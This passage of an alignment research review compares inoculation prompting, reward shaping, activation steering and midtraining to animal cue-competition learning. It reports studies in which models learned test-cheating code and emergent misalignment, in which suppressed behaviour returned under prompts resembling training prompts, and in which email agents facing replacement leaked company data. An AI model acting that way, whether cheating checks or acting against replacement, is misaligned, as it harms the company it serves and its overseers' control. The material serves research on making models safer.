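One of their experiments resembles a blocking experiment even more closely, because it created the first association deliberately. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when the prompt was "You are Alice" and Spanish when it was "You are Bob." They then trained it only on German answers. If the prompt in this second stage was "You are a helpful assistant," the model started speaking German as Bob too, but if it was "You are Alice," the model kept speaking Spanish as Bob. The Alice prompt already predicted German, so the new answers taught the model little about other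 prompts.

The Alice prompt did not protect a model that skipped the first stage, but that model had also never learned to speak Spanish as Bob. In a similar experiment with Spanish and capitals, a name associated with Spanish worked about as well as explicitly asking for Spanish, but a name associated with capitals worked less well than explicitly asking for them.

A prompt that has nothing to do with the trait can also suppress it, by overshadowing instead of blocking. If the same prompt appears in every training example, the model may link the trait partly to that prompt. The Rescorla-Wagner rule shows the difference. Suppose the training answers always show the trait, and a general cue that is present in every conversation is as salient as the added prompt:

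| Added prompt | Prompt's strength before training | General cue's strength after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 1.00 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0.50 |
| Asks for the trait | 0.95 | 0.025 |

The relevant prompt blocks only the trait it describes, while the irrelevant prompt weakens every trait in the data, including those the developers want. Riché and Warncke (2026) make a similar distinction in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, where they call the indiscriminate effect conditionalization and argue that it accounts for part of inoculation's reported success.

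To test this, they repeated seven published setups and added irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about the planet Venus. In most setups, these prompts also suppressed some traits, occasionally as much as the inoculation prompts did. The inoculation prompts often weakened the wanted trait too. In the Spanish-and-capitals setup, however, irrelevant prompts suppressed neither trait, so conditionalization can't explain the effect of the inoculation prompts there.

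Riché and Warncke also replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of paraphrases, so that no fixed wording could become a cue. If inoculation worked only by blocking, this should restore the wanted trait but not the unwanted one, since every paraphrase still asks for the unwanted trait. This happened with two pairs of traits, but in most of the other setups the unwanted trait also returned. They ran each condition only once, and paraphrasing may have weakened inoculation itself, so the results don't show how much of the effect comes from blocking and how much from the fixed wording acting as a cue.

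Other evidence suggests that conditionalization is not the full explanation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Its abstract reports that strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, more than placebo prompts did. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, which would be surprising if the model had only tied the misalignment to that prompt.

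If blocking is the mechanism, the prompts that inoculate best should be those that already elicit the trait before training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt elicited the trait and how well it inoculated against it. In one setting, however, none of their prompts made the Qwen 2 base model write test-cheating code before training, yet several still inoculated against cheating. Unrelated prompts worked much less well. Perhaps the model quickly learned to associate cheating with a prompt that described it, which would be overshadowing by a highly salient cue rather than blocking.

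Safety training can also stop a prompt from eliciting the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed to elicit bad advice or broad misalignment, possibly because the models rejected harmful requests. Asking a model to play a villainous advisor worked better.

A good inoculation prompt may also be one that elicits worse behavior than the behavior in the training data, as one of the researchers suggested in a comment on an online post about inoculation prompting. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a prompt with a strength of 1.2 would leave an error of −0.2. Training would then push the general cue's strength below zero, which would discourage the trait rather than just fail to teach it.

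How specific the prompt needs to be may depend on the training method. Alex Mallen, one of Wichers's coauthors, notes in an online post that supervised fine-tuning worked best with prompts describing the exact misbehavior. Anthropic found that general prompts worked well in reinforcement learning on answers the model wrote itself.

### Subtracting a concept from the reward

Bhalla and colleagues treat inoculation as one way of "explaining away" a concept. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, the best policy for a reward r is:

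π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is a sum of contributions from separate concepts, developers can subtract an unwanted concept's share:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λs(x, y)

The score s measures how strongly the answer expresses the concept, and λ sets how much to subtract. For example, suppose a reward adds a bonus of 0.3 to every answer with a list, and β is 0.1. Training would multiply the odds of a list by e³, or about 20. If s is 1 for answers with lists and 0 for others, setting λ to 0.3 cancels the bonus. Setting it to 0.4 would overcorrect, reducing the odds to 37% of their starting value.

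Reward shaping does this subtraction directly. Inoculation prompting and activation steering instead make the concept more likely before the model learns from an answer. Steering adds a vector for the concept to the model's activations during training. Data filtering removes the examples, or individual tokens, that teach the concept.

In terms of cue competition, prompting and steering add a cue that already predicts the outcome. Reward shaping leaves less of the outcome to predict, and filtering removes some of the trials.

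Bhalla and colleagues tested all four methods on the traits they had planted in Llama-3.1-8B's training data, such as overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins, which appeared in half of the model's answers to one set of test questions. They also tried to undo formatting habits the model had learned from Dolci, such as bold text, tables and emoji.

| Method | Planted traits | Formatting habits |
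|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Substantial reductions | Less consistent |
| Activation steering | Substantial reductions | Less consistent |
| Reward shaping | Substantial reductions | Among the best results |
| Token filtering | Less reliable for broad traits | Among the best results |

Token filtering suits a habit that appears in a few identifiable words or symbols, but overconfidence can be spread across a whole answer, so removing individual tokens leaves much of the signal in place.

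The results also depended on how the researchers detected the concept. The formula assumes that concepts are independent, but formatting habits are not, and targeting one usually reduced others too. A simple probe for bold text, for instance, could detect heavy formatting in general. Sparse autoencoder features were more precise but often reduced the target habit less.

The methods differed more in their effect on refusals. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve refusal of harmful requests, so the researchers left it out of their main comparison. Reward shaping was the most consistent method across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It could also strengthen refusals beyond what the model would learn from the data, whereas filtering could only stop the data from weakening them.

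Activation steering worked poorly at first. The researchers steered the model while it trained on preferred answers, and it became less responsive to the refusal vector, apparently because it learned to counteract it. Steering toward refusal on the rejected answers worked better, because it accounted for the refusals that the data trained the model to avoid.

None of the methods reliably removed a behavior when the preference data contained little evidence about it. The best method for each of four prompt-specific behaviors reduced that behavior on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for made-up links. Changing the competition in one stage also does not undo what the model learned in an earlier one. Even strong reward shaping barely changed general sycophancy, mostly returning it to the already high level that supervised fine-tuning had produced.

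### Suppressed behavior can return

An inoculated model may still show the unwanted behavior when a prompt resembles the one used in training. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice, always with a prompt describing a malicious, evil assistant. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

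That prompt asks for bad behavior, so some of the increase could be obedience. Harmless prompts provide better evidence that the model has learned something it doesn't normally show. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in a model inoculated during training on insecure code. A prompt about teaching a cybersecurity class sometimes brought out misalignment in a model trained on the educational version of the dataset, but not in the original model.

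Dubiński and colleagues studied models whose fine-tuning could make them identify as Adolf Hitler. One inoculation prompt asked for answers that a famous person from the 20th century might give. Without a system prompt, none of the inoculated models identified as Hitler, but with the inoculation prompt the rate was 90%. In a related experiment with a different prompt, inoculation reduced misaligned answers only from 11% to 6%, and a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless character increased them.

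Kwon and colleagues tested whether they could predict which prompts would bring a behavior back. For each prompt, they recorded the model's internal activations just before it answered and compared them with its average activations on the inoculated training examples. The more similar the activations were, the more often the behavior returned. For misalignment, the rank correlations were 0.89 and 0.77 in the two model sizes, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity between the prompts' texts. For capital letters, the activation correlations were 0.90 and 0.92, while text similarity had weak negative correlations.

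These correlations suggest that developers should search for risky prompts using the model's representations, since a prompt can trigger the behavior even if it doesn't look like the training prompt to a person. But the correlations do not prove that similar activations cause the behavior to return, and both models belonged to the same family.

Some prompts still bring out misalignment when inoculation is moved to an earlier stage. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in the inoculation prompts. Misalignment rose from 0.21 under the default prompt to 0.51 under a prompt containing that word. Prompts about a sandbox or a simulation also raised it, and even prompts that negated the original one often brought the behavior back.

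These results parallel the dispute over whether an overshadowed animal fails to learn about a cue or learns about it but doesn't respond to it. An inoculated model can learn the unwanted behavior but show it only in certain contexts. Comparing the original and fine-tuned models on the same varied prompts can help distinguish what fine-tuning taught the model from obedience to the prompt.

### Teaching values before behaviors

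Developers can also try to influence the competition by changing what a model learns first. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained pretrained models on synthetic documents about their intended values, then fine-tuned them on examples of the intended behavior. Training on the documents is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

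Its simplest experiment used preferences about cheese. One Llama-3.1-8B model was trained on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Both were then trained on the same examples of the preferences, such as favoring cream cheese over Brie. The first model then preferred affordable options in areas such as art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese examples showed these values more weakly.

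In a more practical test, models acted as company email agents that discovered they might be replaced. They could respond with harmful actions, such as leaking company data. The documents explained why a model should accept its own replacement, and the later fine-tuning used only short conversations. The table gives average rates of misaligned behavior:

| Model | Before the training | Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
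|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

When trained on the documents first, the models needed about 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach comparable results, but this advantage shrank with more fine-tuning. With enough examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero misalignment with or without the documents. It is less clear whether early documents still help when later training is extensive or conflicts with them.

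*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a fictional job assigning crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about dispatchers who followed a fairness charter, and others read about dispatchers who maximized profit. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read the charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had read the profit documents.

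Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored the other motive largely removed these preferences. The charter model then followed the charter 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. The charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so the new examples changed its choices more than what it said about the charter.

This fragility is consistent with competition between cues, since only the examples where the two motives conflict can distinguish them. In CoinRun, rare levels where the cues conflicted had a similarly large effect on the agents.

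The documents also had less effect on rules that the fine-tuning examples did not demonstrate. They raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% and Gemma-3-27B's from 26% to 37%. Removing demonstrations of those rules from the documents made the gains smaller. Most conditions had only one training run, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

Evidence on whether the effects last is mixed. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that the advantage from its documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. Baines and colleagues cite a more favorable result from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution could survive later reinforcement learning.

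### What pretraining text teaches about AI

Pretraining data contain many descriptions of how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether these descriptions influence a model's own behavior. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, changing only the material about AI. In two conditions, about 1% of the training data consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faced a high-stakes decision and acted either well or badly.

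The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. Some scenarios had inspired the synthetic documents, while others came from textbooks that the researchers had not used to generate documents.

| Pretraining data about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios used for documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
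| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples therefore helped much more than removing bad ones. The model trained on aligned documents was still better aligned than the model trained on ordinary web text after both went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the first made misaligned choices 9% of the time and the second 34%.

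These scenarios offered two written options, so they are weaker evidence of how a model would act as an agent. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a test using documents from the same study. Misaligned documents made a model less aligned in similar scenarios, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. On more realistic tests of conversations and agents, models trained on aligned documents scored similarly to those trained on misaligned ones.

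### Whether early values block later ones

The simplest explanation of Tice and colleagues' base-model results is direct learning. The documents describe how an AI assistant behaves, and the model predicts that an AI assistant will behave that way. This explanation doesn't require competition with a later cue. The researchers also got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the final 10% of base-model training, so they didn't need to start very early.

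One result goes against a simple blocking account, in which learning about bad behavior first prevents a model from learning better behavior later. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to a behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. Similarly, Im and Li's models learned the opposite of a persona faster after first learning the persona.

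The cheese experiment is a better candidate for blocking, because two values could explain the same later examples. But direct learning from the documents could also have contributed, since they had some effect without the cheese examples. Unlike Kamin's rats, the model also needed an explanation. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the documents had to explain the behavior as a result of the value, and that mentioning the two together was not enough.

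The missing control is a model trained on unrelated documents and then on the same cheese examples. Researchers would measure the value that the other set of documents would have taught. If the cheese examples increase pro-American answers by 10 percentage points after unrelated documents, but by only 2 after documents about affordability, then the affordability explanation hindered learning of the rival value, as blocking predicts. If the increase is 10 points in both cases, the documents added one value without blocking the other.

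Baines and colleagues did include models that read unrelated documents, but their task can't separate these explanations. Following the charter meant giving up profit, so a stronger preference for the charter looks the same as weaker learning about profit. To tell them apart, a test needs to measure the two values on separate questions, as the cheese experiment did, and compare each model before and after the shared examples.

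Testing whether order matters requires another group of models trained on the same documents after the behavioral examples, or mixed in with them. If these models learn the intended value just as well, the benefit comes from the documents' content, not from teaching the value first.
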